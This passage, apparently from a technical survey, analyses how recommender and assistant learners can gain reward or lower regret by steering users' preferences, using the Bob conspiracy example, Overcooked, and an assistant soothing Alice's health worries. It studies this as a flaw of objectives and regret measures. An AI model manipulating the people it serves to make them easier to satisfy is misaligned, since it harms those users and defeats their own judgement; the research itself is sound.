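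Mandal and colleagues give an example in which retraining can't stay at the better policy. There is one state and two actions, a and b, and the policy takes a with probability p. The rewards are 0.5 − εp for a and 0.5 + εp for b. Always taking b is stable under retraining and earns 0.5 a step. Taking a with probability 1/4 earns an average of 0.5 + ε/8 a step, because occasionally taking a raises the reward for b. But b has a higher reward than a under this policy, so a learner that treats the environment as fixed drops a when it retrains.

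### How strong the convergence conditions are

To guarantee that retraining converges, Mandal and colleagues add a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared entries of the occupancy measure, which here counts expected discounted visits to each combination of state and action. The penalty favours policies that spread their visits, and it makes the best policy change smoothly when the environment does. Retraining then converges to a stable policy for the penalised objective if

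λ > 12 S^(3/2) (2ε_r + 5Sε_p)/(1 − γ)⁴,

where S is the number of states, γ is the discount factor, and ε_r and ε_p limit how strongly the rewards and transitions respond to a change in the occupancy measure. The number of rounds of retraining needed grows only with the logarithm of the required precision.

The size of λ is a problem. With ten states, a discount factor of 0.9, transitions that don't respond and rewards that respond with ε_r = 0.01, the condition requires a λ above about 76,000. If the reward at each step is at most 1, the discounted total is at most 10. The penalty is then so much larger that the reward has little effect on the resulting policy, which mostly spreads its visits.

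The condition is probably much stricter than necessary. Mandal and colleagues tested retraining in a grid world where an agent steers towards a goal and other agents can override its moves. With λ = 1 and the same discount factor, retraining settled when the other agents adjusted smoothly but did not when they switched abruptly. They also prove a bound on how far a retrained policy falls short of the optimum. The bound shrinks to zero as ε_r and ε_p do, but it depends on γ in a similar way and is just as loose for moderate effects.

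Unlike the results for drifting MDPs, these results do not assume a variation budget. A performative environment can change a great deal, as long as the same policy always produces the same environment. If the environment is a person, this means that their response depends only on the current policy, not on earlier ones.

*Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) relaxes this by letting the next environment depend on the current one as well as on the policy. Retraining still converges, under a condition on λ comparable to the original one. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process*, Mandal and Radanović (2024) study large problems whose rewards and transitions are linear in a set of features. They prove convergence to a stable policy without the explicit dependence on the number of states.

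### Finding the optimal policy instead

Most work on performative reinforcement learning looks for stable policies because retraining leads to them. In *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Huang (2025) report the first algorithm that provably reaches an optimal policy in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the required precision.

Their algorithm makes a small random change to the current policy, deploys the changed policy, and measures its value in the environment that results. It then does the same with the opposite change. The difference between the two values shows whether the change helps after the environment has responded. The algorithm averages many of these comparisons, then moves the policy a little in the direction that seems best.

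Applied to the coins, a method of this kind would move past the accurate forecast of 0.767 to the exaggerated one of 0.9.

The guarantee requires the environment to respond smoothly and every policy to visit every state with at least some minimum frequency. It also requires a bonus for random behaviour that is large relative to the environment's response, so "optimal" refers to reward plus bonus. Chen and Huang point out that the guarantees for stable policies need a similar condition, so their result assumes little more and reaches a better policy. In their simulation, their method also did better than retraining on the reward without the bonus.

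The number of policy evaluations grows as the fourth power of the precision, so halving the error takes about 16 times as many evaluations. In a simulation, the extra evaluations only take computing time. With real users, each one requires deploying a slightly different policy and waiting for people to adapt to it.

In all of this work, the reward is the learner's return. It could represent welfare or revenue, and the theorems hold either way. If it is measured in clicks, the optimal policy changes people in whatever ways produce more clicks, and a learner that only retrains may miss such changes.

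### Tastes that move towards what people like

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, model a user's taste as a vector p of length 1 and each item as a vector q of length 1. The components might stand for film genres. The user's affinity for an item is the inner product p·q, which is 1 if the item matches the user's taste exactly, 0 if the user is indifferent and −1 if the item is the exact opposite. After each recommendation, the taste becomes

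p + η(p·q)q, rescaled to length 1,

where η sets how easily the user changes. People move towards items they like and away from items they dislike. This is the reverse of satiation, since repeating a liked item makes it more popular.

The consequences are drastic. For a fixed η, the quantity 1/(p·q)² − 1 shrinks by a factor of (1 + η)² each time the system recommends the same item. Suppose the user barely likes an item, with an affinity of 0.1, and η is also 0.1:

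| Recommendations of the item so far | Affinity for it |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.56 |
| 30 | 0.87 |
| 50 | 0.996 |

Regret in this model is measured against a reward of 1 at every step, the most any recommendation could earn. The shortfalls add up to a total regret that never exceeds about 18, even over a million steps. Dean and Morgenstern conclude that maximising ratings is almost trivial. A system only needs to find one item the user mildly likes and keep recommending it.

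By the end, the user's taste has changed to match the item exactly. Using policy regret instead of external regret would make no difference, because no strategy could have earned more than 18 additional points. If the user slightly dislikes the item at the start, the same rule drives the affinity to −1.

Dean and Morgenstern therefore propose a second objective, the inner product of the user's current taste with the initial one. Repeating the item in the table eventually scores only 0.1 a step on this measure, so its regret over a million steps is about 900,000, compared with 18 when the objective is ratings.

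To keep a user's taste where it is, a system must recommend items whose effects cancel out. For example, it could alternate between two items that lie 30 degrees on either side of the user's taste, so that their pulls nearly balance. The user would have an affinity of about 0.87 for both, so the loss in ratings would be modest. Dean and Morgenstern give an algorithm that computes a suitable mix of items if the selection is varied enough. When the algorithm knows the initial taste, its regret on the second objective grows only as the logarithm of the number of steps. Learning the initial taste is harder, because the system learns about it by recommending items, and those recommendations change it.

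They use "affinity" to mean ratings or watch time and treat it as the standard goal of a recommender. They don't claim that it measures welfare once tastes can change. The second objective doesn't measure welfare either, because it penalises every change in taste, including a new interest the user is glad to have found.

### Benchmarks a recommender can and can't match

Agarwal and Brown (2022), in *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences*, let the user choose. In each round, the system shows a menu of k items out of n, and the user picks one. The user's memory v records the share of past choices that went to each item. After t choices, picking item i changes it to

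v′ = (t × v + e_i)/(t + 1),

where e_i is the vector with 1 for item i and 0 for all the others. An unknown preference model turns the memory into a score for every item, and the user picks each item on the menu with a probability proportional to its score. If one item on a menu of two has a score of 0.6 and the other 0.2, the user picks the first 75 per cent of the time.

The reward for the chosen item goes to the platform. Agarwal and Brown describe it as advertising revenue, watch time or purchases, and it may change arbitrarily from round to round. The system must also keep the user's overall choices diverse, which they express as a minimum entropy. (Entropy is highest when all items have equal shares.)

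No algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than T against either of two natural comparison strategies, even if it knows the preference model exactly and each item's score is a linear function of its own share.

- **The best mix of choices available from a balanced memory.** A system might be able to get a very profitable mix from a user whose past choices were evenly spread. But those choices change the memory, and the mix may no longer be available to someone with the new memory.
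- **The best fixed way of choosing menus.** Some ways of choosing menus pay off only late in the run, and only if the system has followed them from the start. By the time the rewards reveal which one was right, it may be too late to change course, as in the first-move trap.

Agarwal and Brown instead compare the system with mixes of choices it could get from the user regardless of the user's memory. Suppose item A is the most profitable. A user with no taste for A picks it at most 20 per cent of the time from any menu, while an enthusiast picks it 80 per cent of the time. A mix with 50 per cent A is available only from users who already like A, so the comparison excludes it and allows A a share of at most 20 per cent.

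The algorithm's regret against the best sufficiently diverse mix of this kind is of order T^(3/4), up to logarithmic factors. Over a million rounds, that averages about 0.03 per round, ignoring those factors and constants. The restriction on mixes is less severe if every item keeps a high enough minimum score, because nearly all high-entropy mixes are then available from every memory.

The algorithm first estimates the preference model while keeping the user's choices nearly even, then uses the estimate to choose high-reward menus. This works only if the user's behaviour near a balanced memory is enough to predict their behaviour in any other memory state. Polynomial preference models of limited degree meet this condition, but many neural networks don't.

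Without a property of this kind, learning can take far too long, because memory is an average over the whole past. Moving it a given distance takes ten times as many rounds after 10,000 choices as after 1,000. Suppose the system had to observe the user at 31 different memories, and moving from any one of them to any other raised some item's share by at least 50 percentage points and lowered another's by at least 50. The system would need at least 190,000 rounds, even if it could force every choice.

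Agarwal and Brown argue that diversity makes learning easier and protects users from "rabbit holes", since a user whose choices have become concentrated may be hard to bring back to a wider range. The benchmark excludes profits that are available only from a user who has already changed. But a regret bound limits only how far the system's revenue can fall below the benchmark, so it wouldn't stop the system from turning users into enthusiasts for item A. In this model, the separate entropy requirement limits how far the system can push users toward item A.

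## Treating the preference as part of the state

In most of the models above, the rewards change according to a fixed rule. In the rebounding bandit, for example, the reward function is stationary if the state includes satiation. Treating Bob's preferences the same way gives the agent an ordinary planning problem. This simplifies the mathematics, but someone still has to decide which of Bob's ratings should count.

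### One process, two labels

Under the usual definition of "non-stationary", the same bandit can be called stationary or non-stationary. The first section showed this with an example from Liu and colleagues, in which a hidden coin flip before each round sets the second action's chance of a reward to 0 or 1. The same ambiguity affects every bandit with random rewards, since any of them becomes non-stationary if each round's actual reward is treated as its own distribution, with all the probability on one number.

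The description also affects regret. Someone who knew each coin flip would take the second action when it was certain to pay 1 and otherwise take the first, which pays 0.8 on average. That earns an average of 0.9 a round. A learner can't predict a fair coin, so it can average at most 0.8. Over a million rounds, a learner that averages 0.8 has a dynamic regret of 100,000 if the description includes the coin flips and zero if it includes only the 50–50 odds.

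Liu and colleagues instead define a stationary bandit using only the rewards an agent could receive, so two bandits that give every agent the same experience always get the same label. A bandit is stationary if, for any sequence of actions, the probabilities of the resulting rewards are the same whichever rounds the agent takes those actions in. The coin-flip bandit is stationary under this definition, but it would not be if a new flip came only once every 100 rounds on average. Two tries of the second action in successive rounds would then almost always give the same reward, while two tries a thousand rounds apart would match only about half the time.

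The agent's actions never affect later rewards in these bandits. The definition therefore doesn't cover Bob, because whether influencing him at step 2 earns −100 or +100 depends on what the system did at step 1. But his case can also be described in more than one way.

### What the learner can observe

Suppose the system influences Bob twice, does nothing twice and then influences him again:

| Step | Action | Reward | Bob's preference state |
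|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Influence | −100 | natural |
| 2 | Influence | +100 | influenced |
| 3 | Nothing | −100 | influenced |
| 4 | Nothing | +10 | natural |
| 5 | Influence | −100 | natural |

If the learner observes the last column, it has an MDP with two states and four fixed rewards. It can learn that a one-time loss of 100 leads to a state where every further act of influence earns 100.

With the last column hidden, the reward for the same action seems to drift, from −100 to +100 and back to −100. Hiding Bob's preferences doesn't prevent steering, because a policy of always influencing him needs no information about him. A learner that has no information about preference states and picks its actions by coin flip will record an average reward of 0 for influence and −45 for doing nothing, so influence will look better.

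The learner may also be able to infer the hidden preferences. Bob's preferences depend only on the system's last action, so remembering that action is enough. Other people's preferences depend on much more, but a recommender has a long record of their clicks, likes and comments. Carroll and colleagues think such a record is probably enough to recover many aspects of a user's preferences. A system can therefore respond to preference states that its designers never represented explicitly.

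Designers who want an explicit model could learn it from many people. Carroll and colleagues sketch a procedure that learns one reward function for each preference state from the people currently in it, then estimates from past records how people move between states. It assumes that people in the same state give the same ratings and react alike. It also assumes that designers can tell which state each person is in, although earlier simulated experiments inferred this from the user's history.

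### The dynamic-reward MDP

The model that Carroll and colleagues use for such problems is the dynamic-reward MDP, or DR-MDP. It has five parts:

- S, a set of states of the outside world,
- Θ, a set of preference states,
- A, a set of actions,
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a, taken in state s when the person is in preference state θ, leads to state s′ and preference state θ′,
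- R_θ(s, a, s′), a separate reward function for each θ, which scores taking action a in state s and arriving in s′.

Carroll and colleagues call θ a "cognitive state" because it includes anything that affects how the person rates things, such as beliefs and moods. R_θ is the reward function that the best available reward-learning method would produce for a person in that cognitive state.

Whether something belongs in θ or in s is again a matter of description. Someone who has just eaten breakfast doesn't want another one. One could call this a new preference, or record hunger in s and keep the preference fixed. Carroll and colleagues lean towards the second option for hunger and for changes of belief, but current reward-learning methods don't separate either from preferences.

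In a DR-MDP, unlike an MDP that only includes θ in its state, each R_θ can score any step, including steps when the person is in a different preference state. Natural Bob rates the conspiracy material at −100 even for steps when Bob is a conspiracy theorist. Every step therefore has two scores, one from natural Bob and one from conspiracy-theorist Bob.

A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it has the highest expected total reward when every step is scored with R_θ. For natural Bob, the optimal policy is always to do nothing, while for influenced Bob it is always to influence him, even if he starts out natural. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP "normatively ambiguous" when, as here, no policy is optimal with respect to every preference state the person could reach.

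### Real-time reward is a choice

Adding θ to the state doesn't remove this ambiguity. The combined state at step t is (s_t, θ_t) and the next one is (s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1}), so a reward function for the step has two preference states to draw on. The usual reading takes the first and ignores the second. Carroll and colleagues call the result real-time reward:

sum over t of R_{θ_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).

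This rule produced Bob's totals in the first section. It is also roughly what a recommender maximises when it learns from total clicks, since each click comes from the user as they are at that moment. But other rules fit the same states and transitions equally well. Over four steps, starting with natural Bob, they give these totals:

| Who scores each step | Always do nothing | Always influence |
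|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is when the system acts (real-time reward) | 40 | 200 |
| Bob as he is one step later | 40 | 400 |
| Natural Bob throughout | 40 | −400 |
| Influenced Bob throughout | −400 | 400 |

One can defend real-time reward by arguing that the person living through a moment should judge it. But adding up these judgements also requires a common scale for ratings made at different times, and Carroll and colleagues give an example where this matters a great deal. A person has two preference states and in both rates inaction 5 points above influence. In the first state, the person rates inaction 5 and influence 0. In the second, the ratings are 25 and 20. Influence leads to the second state, and inaction leads to the first.

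Doing nothing for four steps earns a real-time reward of 20. Influencing three times and then doing nothing earns 0 + 20 + 20 + 25 = 65. The policy with the highest real-time reward therefore keeps influencing the person, even though the person never wants it to.

If the higher ratings mean that the person is much happier in the second state, a defender of real-time reward could accept this result. But the person may just be rating more generously. Subtracting 20 from both ratings in the second state would leave the person's preferences unchanged, but never acting would then earn the most reward. Carroll and colleagues would follow the judgment that the person makes in both states. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues more generally that the goal of aligning AI with human preferences is underdetermined without assumptions about which of a person's evolving preferences should count.

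### Any objective can become an ordinary MDP

Given those assumptions, let ξ be the full record of a run, with all its states, preference states and actions, and let U(ξ) be the score that the chosen objective gives it. Carroll and colleagues prove (Theorem 2) that for every such U, there is an ordinary MDP with exactly the same optimal policies.

The proof constructs this MDP by using the whole history so far as the state. Every reward is zero until the run ends, when the agent receives U(ξ). If the system influences Bob for four steps, the final reward is 200 when U is real-time reward and −400 when U scores every step by natural Bob's preferences. These two choices of U give MDPs with the same states and transitions, and a planning algorithm works equally well in both. So standard methods can optimize any objective of this kind, but the theorem gives no reason to prefer one over another.

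It also doesn't make the new MDP easy to learn. With two actions, the number of possible histories at least doubles at every step, so there are more than a million after 20 steps, and the regret bounds for MDPs in earlier sections grow with the number of states. Real-time reward avoids this problem because the state only has to include s and the current θ. That convenience may be part of its appeal, but it isn't evidence that real-time reward scores the right preferences.

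### When influence pays in the long run

Theorem 1 of Carroll and colleagues gives conditions under which maximising real-time reward leads to influence:

- There are finitely many states and two preference states, the person's original one and a changed one.
- Chance plays no part in the transitions.
- The change happens only if the agent takes a particular action in a state it can reach.
- Once changed, the person never changes back.

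The theorem compares two long-run averages of real-time reward per step. One is the average under some policy after the change, and the other is the best average the agent can earn without ever causing the change. If the first is even slightly higher, every optimal policy causes the change once the horizon is long enough.

The agent needs a certain number of steps to reach the right state and influence the person, and these steps can lower its total reward only by a limited amount. Afterwards it gains, on average, at least the margin per step over an agent that leaves the person alone. The accumulated gain must eventually exceed the initial loss.

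The theorem doesn't cover Bob as described so far, because he recovers as soon as the system does nothing. If a single exposure instead makes him a conspiracy theorist for life, all four conditions hold. The average is 100 for influencing him at every step after the change and 10 for never influencing him.

To see how the margin affects the horizon, let influenced Bob rate further influence at 10 + g instead of 100. Over H steps, constant influence earns −100 + (10 + g)(H − 1), and doing nothing earns 10H. Influence earns more when

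H > 1 + 110/g.

| Influenced Bob's rating of influence | Margin g | Shortest horizon at which influence wins |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 3 steps |
| 12 | 2 | 57 steps |
| 10.1 | 0.1 | 1,102 steps |
| 10 | 0 | none |

A stronger objection from natural Bob would only delay the point at which influence gives the higher total reward. If he rated the first exposure at −1,000,000 and influenced Bob's rating were 100 again, that point would come at 11,113 steps. Natural Bob's objection counts only once because influenced Bob replaces him after the first step and approves at every step after that.

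Shortening the horizon doesn't always help, because some kinds of influence increase reward only in the short run. Clickbait gets a click today but makes users trust the system less, so an agent that looks only one step ahead may choose clickbait that an agent with a longer horizon would avoid. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

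### Why one-way changes break learning guarantees

Theorem 1 concerns the best policy for an agent that already knows how Bob will react, but many guarantees for an agent that has to learn this in an MDP assume that it can return to any state. The regret bound for SWUCRL2-CW, for example, is proportional to the diameter, the expected travel time between the two states hardest to connect. No policy leads from the permanently influenced Bob back to the natural one, so the diameter is infinite and the bound is useless. If he had a one in 1,000 chance of recovering at each step of inaction, the diameter would be 1,000, compared with 1 for the original Bob.

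Even a policy's average reward now depends on the starting point. Always doing nothing averages 10 if Bob starts out natural and −100 if he starts out influenced. Textbook treatments of average reward typically assume ergodicity, which makes the long-run average the same from every starting point. Carroll and colleagues drop this assumption and define the average separately for each starting state and preference state.

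A better algorithm can't solve this problem. Two men could be identical until their first exposure to the agent's influence, which would permanently change either of them. Afterwards, the first man would rate further influence at +100, while the second would rate everything at −100. The agent can find out which man it is dealing with only by influencing him.

Let f be the expected share of the run that comes after the first exposure. Compared with the best policy from the start, and ignoring the one-off loss from the exposure, the agent loses on average at least 90(1 − f) per step with the first man, because it waited, and it loses 110f per step with the second, because it went ahead with the exposure. Whatever f is, one of these losses is at least 49.5 per step, so regret grows in proportion to the length of the run, as it does in the first-move trap, which has an adversary in place of the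 person.

One could instead compare the agent with the best policy starting from the man's current condition. The agent would then have no further regret after ruining the second man, since every policy earns −100 from that point.

Another option is to give the agent a new person in every episode. If people react alike, the agent can learn from earlier people how later ones will react, and the guarantees for episodic MDPs apply again. But starting a new episode resets only the agent's problem and doesn't undo the changes to people in earlier episodes.

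### Steering as ordinary planning

Once θ is part of the state, one can argue that steering needs no special treatment, because reinforcement learning is meant to find plans that give up some reward now for a larger reward later. An agent that influences Bob does this just as a robot does when it takes a detour to reach a charging station. Carroll and colleagues describe users' preference dynamics as part of the environment that a recommender has to model, at least implicitly, to maximise its reward.

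Influence can also be the purpose of the system. People use educational assistants and therapy chatbots partly because they want to change. A lasting change isn't necessarily harmful either, as learning to read shows.

The AI trainer from the first section, which can nudge a tired Diana to exercise, best supports this view. Its best policy under real-time reward is to nudge her at every step, and she may well be grateful.

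Apart from the labels, this is exactly Bob's DR-MDP, with energised Diana in the place of influenced Bob. Any objective that depends only on the mathematical structure must therefore treat the two alike. Real-time reward recommends influence in both cases, and a rule that always follows the person's original preferences recommends inaction in both. If the right course is to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, no such objective gets both cases right. (Some people would deny that nudging Diana is right. She may have good reasons for wanting to be left in peace, and overriding them could be paternalistic.)

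One could object that the model leaves out whatever makes the cases different, such as Diana's health or the falsehood of the conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller description could distinguish the cases, but doubt that designers could elicit and represent everything relevant in practice. Their doubt is plausible for a system that deals with millions of people on every subject, but less convincing for an exercise app, whose designers could reasonably decide in advance which changes to encourage.

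R_θ also doesn't take the next preference state θ′ as an input; it scores only the action and the change in the outside world. Tired Diana may hate every nudge and still want to become someone who enjoys exercise, but a DR-MDP can't directly represent that wish. Carroll and colleagues suggest that future versions could let reward functions score changes of preference. Natural Bob could then give his conversion a low score and tired Diana could give hers a high one, which would make the two problems mathematically different. But these scores would still come from a person in a particular preference state, and influenced Bob might well approve of having been converted.

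## How regret guarantees favour steering

If an agent can change its user's preferences, its regret may be low only because the user has come to want what the agent does, so low regret doesn't show that the agent serves the user well. Bob's example is small enough that we can calculate how much each kind of regret favours steering the user in this way.

### Bob's regret table

Suppose Bob starts in his natural state and the system serves him for T steps, where T is at least 3. The system either always does nothing or always influences him. The table applies the definitions of regret to the ratings that Carroll and colleagues chose for Bob. The calculations are an illustration, not a published result.

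| Measure | Always do nothing | Always influence |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward | 10T | 100T − 200 |
| External regret | 0 | 0 |
| Dynamic regret | 0 | 110 |
| Policy regret | 90T − 200 | 0 |
| Regret by natural Bob's standard | 0 | 110T |
| Regret by influenced Bob's standard | 200T | 0 |

A system that does nothing receives a reward of +10 at every step. One that always influences Bob receives −100 at the first step and +100 at each of the remaining T − 1 steps, for a total of 100T − 200.

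External regret compares this total with what the best single action would have earned on the reward functions that occurred. If the system does nothing, natural Bob's ratings apply throughout. Inaction then scores 10T and influence scores −100T, so the system took the better action and has zero external regret. If the system always influences Bob, natural Bob's ratings apply once and influenced Bob's apply T − 1 times. Influence then scores 100T − 200 and inaction scores 10 − 100(T − 1) = 110 − 100T. Influence is now the better action, so external regret is again zero.

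Dynamic regret uses the same reward functions but compares the system's reward with that of the best action at each step. Doing nothing is always the best action for natural Bob, so a system that does nothing has no dynamic regret. A system that always influences him gets −100 at step 1, when doing nothing would have scored +10, so its regret is 110. From step 2 on, influence is the best action, so its regret stays at 110.

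Policy regret compares what a policy earned with what another policy would have earned from the start. Always influencing Bob would have earned 100T − 200, so doing nothing has a policy regret of 90T − 200. That is 70 points after three steps, and it grows by 90 with each further step. No sequence of actions earns more than constant influence, so constant influence has no policy regret.

Each of the last two rows uses the ratings of one version of Bob for every step, whatever state he is in. Under natural Bob's ratings, the best possible total is 10T and constant influence scores −100T, a difference of 110T. Under influenced Bob's ratings, the best possible total is 100T and constant inaction scores −100T, a difference of 200T.

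### An objection that counts once

Natural Bob rates influence 110 points below inaction. By his standard, this loss counts at every step, but dynamic regret includes it only at the first step.

If influence takes longer to change Bob, its dynamic regret is higher but still doesn't grow with the length of the run. If Bob changed only after 1,000 exposures in a row, constant influence would have a dynamic regret of 110,000. Over a million steps, that is 0.11 per step, compared with 110 per step by natural Bob's standard.

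This loss is tiny compared with a typical regret bound. Most of the theorems assume rewards between 0 and 1, so we can rescale Bob's ratings by adding 100 and dividing by 200. The ratings −100, +10 and +100 become 0, 0.55 and 1, and the dynamic regret of 110 becomes 0.55. For a million steps with a variation budget of 1, which covers Bob's one change, the restart bound is about 12,600 before constants and logarithms.

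External regret gives even less information. A system that influences Bob at random 35.5 per cent of the time also has an external regret of about zero, because both actions then score the same on average. But that average is −29 per step, which is worse than either constant policy achieves.

Carroll and colleagues say that an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy makes the person's preferences develop differently than they would have if the agent had done nothing. By this definition, minimising dynamic regret creates no incentive to influence Bob. It favours leaving him alone, but only by 110 points over the whole run.

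A guarantee of low external regret doesn't require influence either, since doing nothing has an external regret of zero. But external regret can fall below zero, so a system that made it as small as possible would influence him. For example, one step of inaction followed by three of influence earns 110, while the best single action scores 0 on the same reward functions, so the external regret is −110. Minimising policy regret also creates an incentive to influence him, and even low policy regret requires influence.

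### Low policy regret requires steering

Policy regret determines almost everything the system does. Suppose it does nothing in n of the T steps, with n less than T. The best it can do is take those n steps first, which gives a total of

10n − 100 + 100(T − n − 1) = 100T − 200 − 90n.

The policy regret is therefore at least 90n. If the regret grows more slowly than T, the share of steps in which the system leaves Bob alone must shrink to zero.

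A published regret bound can therefore guarantee steering. Bob's preferences depend only on the system's last action, so he meets the condition for the block method of Arora and colleagues, in which the learner holds each action for a block of steps. With Exp3 as the base algorithm and rewards between 0 and 1, the learner's policy regret over a million steps is at most about 43,000. Each step of inaction adds at least 0.45 to that regret, so on average the learner can do nothing in at most about 96,000 steps and must influence Bob in at least 90 per cent of the run.

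Requiring low external regret as well as low policy regret would not discourage steering, because always influencing Bob has zero regret of both kinds. Arora and colleagues proved that the two conflict against some adversaries, but they don't conflict here.

Researchers often recommend policy regret to account for what external regret leaves out. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) calls external regret inadequate for adversaries who adapt, and describes policy regret as "the natural benchmark for strategic adaptive opponents".

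That recommendation makes sense for opponents. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) considers an opponent who answers every policy with the most damaging response. The learner's task is to find the policy that does best against the worst response to it, which is the usual goal in a two-player zero-sum game. The learner need not preserve the opponent's strategy. But the system is supposed to serve Bob, so a change in how he responds may also change what it means to serve him.

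Malik, Igoe and colleagues (2023), in *Weighted Tallying Bandits*, study a model in which low policy regret requires changing a person. An action's loss depends on how often the learner has taken it recently, since people's preferences and abilities often depend on what an algorithm has just shown them or asked them to do. The main assumption, "repeated exposure optimality", is that there is an action which, if repeated, eventually gives a smaller loss than any other sequence of actions. They measure regret against the best sequence, so a learner does well only if it finds this action and repeats it long enough for the person to adapt.

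This is probably what everyone wants for a crowdsourcing worker who gets better at a task with practice. But it also describes Bob's case, apart from the first step. Influencing him earns +100 if the system also influenced him at the previous step and −100 otherwise, and no other sequence of actions does better in the long run than influencing him at every step. A system can therefore have low policy regret whether it trains the worker or turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

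### Why Proposition 1 fails for Bob

Cheung and colleagues measure dynamic regret against the sum of ρ*_t, the best average reward if the problem were frozen at time t. They justify this benchmark with Proposition 1, which limits how far any policy can beat it. Bob's case shows how this justification can fail when the agent causes the change.

If the system always does nothing, Bob stays natural, and the best average in every frozen problem is 10. The benchmark is therefore 10T, and the system's dynamic regret is zero. But a policy that always influences him would have earned 100T − 200. Over 100 steps, that is 9,800, against a benchmark of 1,000.

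The proposition allows for a margin, but it is far too small to explain this gap. On the scale from 0 to 1, the benchmark is 0.55T and constant influence earns T − 1. For a problem with one state, the margin is 4√(B_r T), where B_r is the reward budget. The proposition requires a positive budget, but it can be arbitrarily small because the variation is zero in the run where the system does nothing.

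Even a budget of 1, which covers the change that constant influence causes, gives a margin of only 4,000 over a million steps. According to the proposition, no policy could earn more than 554,000, but constant influence earns 999,999. With this budget, constant influence exceeds the stated limit in every run of 84 steps or more.

The mistake would be to apply the proposition to Bob at all, since its proof uses one sequence of reward tables for every policy. Take the reward that some policy receives at step τ. The proof looks up the same action in the table for an earlier step t and allows for the drift between the two tables. With only one state, the entry in the earlier table can't exceed ρ*_t, so the reward at step τ can't exceed ρ*_t by more than the drift. (With several states, the proof also has to account for differences between starting states.)

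If the system does nothing at step 1, the reward table for step 2 gives 0 for influencing Bob, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the system had influenced him at step 1, it would receive 1 instead. The drift in the do-nothing run is zero, so the proof does not allow for this difference.

If we include Bob's preference state in the state of the MDP, the reward function no longer changes and the proposition's assumption holds. The benchmark is then 100 per step, because the best long-run policy is to keep influencing him. This completely changes the dynamic regret of the two policies:

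| How the problem treats Bob's preferences | Dynamic regret of doing nothing | Dynamic regret of always influencing |
|---|---|---|
| As outside drift | 0 | 110 |
| As part of the state | 90T | 200 |

Bob's behaviour and ratings are the same in both rows. If the designer treats changes in Bob's preferences as drift from outside, steering hardly affects dynamic regret, but if the designer treats his preferences as part of the state, low dynamic regret requires steering, much as low policy regret does.

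### Steering that raises the attainable reward

Bob's system steers him towards preferences that allow a higher reward. Carroll and colleagues describe another case, in the cooking game Overcooked. A robot and a person earn 25 points for every soup they deliver. The person also gets up to one extra point for each onion they put in a pot or each plate they deliver, depending on which job they prefer. A soup needs three onions but only one plate, so a person who prefers onions can get up to 2 points more per soup than one who prefers plates.

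People in this model come to like whatever they do. Each onion a person carries moves their taste half the remaining way to a complete preference for onions. If the person starts out caring only about plates, a robot that maximises real-time reward therefore has an incentive to block the plates until the person gives up and carries onions instead.

A robot that leaves the person's taste alone earns up to 2 points less per soup than one that has changed it. Over a long enough game, this difference would produce policy regret. Dynamic regret under the person's present taste wouldn't include the difference, because it compares choices only under that taste.

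### Steering that closes the gap

Regret is the comparison's reward minus the agent's own, so an agent can reduce it by lowering the comparison's reward as well as by raising its own. With external regret, an agent can do this by repeatedly provoking the adversary into making every action worthless. Arora and colleagues write that such an agent is "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad".

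A person's changing tastes create a similar opportunity. Suppose a user rates one of two actions at 0.9 and the other at 0.1, and the two ratings swap every 50 steps. A learner needs 10 steps to notice each swap. In every block of 50 steps, it therefore earns 0.1 for 10 steps and 0.9 for 40, which gives

(10 × 0.1 + 40 × 0.9)/50 = 0.74 per step.

The best action always earns 0.9, so the dynamic regret is 0.16 per step.

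Now suppose the agent could make the user indifferent, so that they rate everything at 0.5. The learner would earn less, but no action would earn more than any other, so it would have no regret. The agent could also freeze the user's tastes, so that the same action always earns 0.9. These numbers are again an illustration, not a published result:

| The user's tastes | Best reward per step | Learner's reward | Dynamic regret | Policy regret against a perfect tracker |
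|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep switching | 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Indifferent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Frozen | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

The perfect tracker in the last column leaves the user's tastes alone and switches actions at the right moments. It earns 0.9 per step, so this form of policy regret reflects the harm of making the user indifferent. Regret against a fixed action wouldn't reflect that harm, because a fixed action would earn an average of 0.5 from a user whose tastes keep switching. The comparison strategy therefore has to be able to change over time, as *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) allows in its version of policy regret.

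Making a user indifferent may take time, but it soon leads to lower dynamic regret than tracking the user's switching tastes. Suppose it takes 100 steps, during which the agent earns nothing while the best action would earn 0.9 per step. The agent's regret then stops growing at 90. A learner that tracks the user's tastes loses 0.16 per step, so its regret passes 90 after about 560 steps and keeps growing.

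A learner that maximises reward wouldn't make the user indifferent, since it would then earn 0.5 instead of 0.74. It also can't calculate its regret, because it doesn't observe the rewards of actions it didn't take. The danger arises when people use regret to choose between algorithms, as they can in a simulation where they know every reward. They would then choose the algorithm that makes users indifferent over one that follows users' tastes with a short delay.

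Freezing the user's tastes is a more realistic worry because it increases the learner's reward as well as reducing its regret. The best available reward stays at 0.9, but the learner no longer loses reward after each switch. In a partly similar hypothetical example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food, but then asks for fast food anyway. If developers train the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it may learn to soothe her worries about her health. Her wishes then no longer conflict, and she is easier to satisfy.

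*Performative Power* (2022), which studies how much a firm can change the people its predictions are about, makes a related distinction between learning and steering. When a firm replaces an old model with a new one, the new model's loss is the sum of two parts:

- its loss on the data that the old model produced,
- the change in its loss because the new model produces different data.

A firm that only learns reduces the first part. A firm that steers also accounts for the second, and can push people "towards more predictable behavior".

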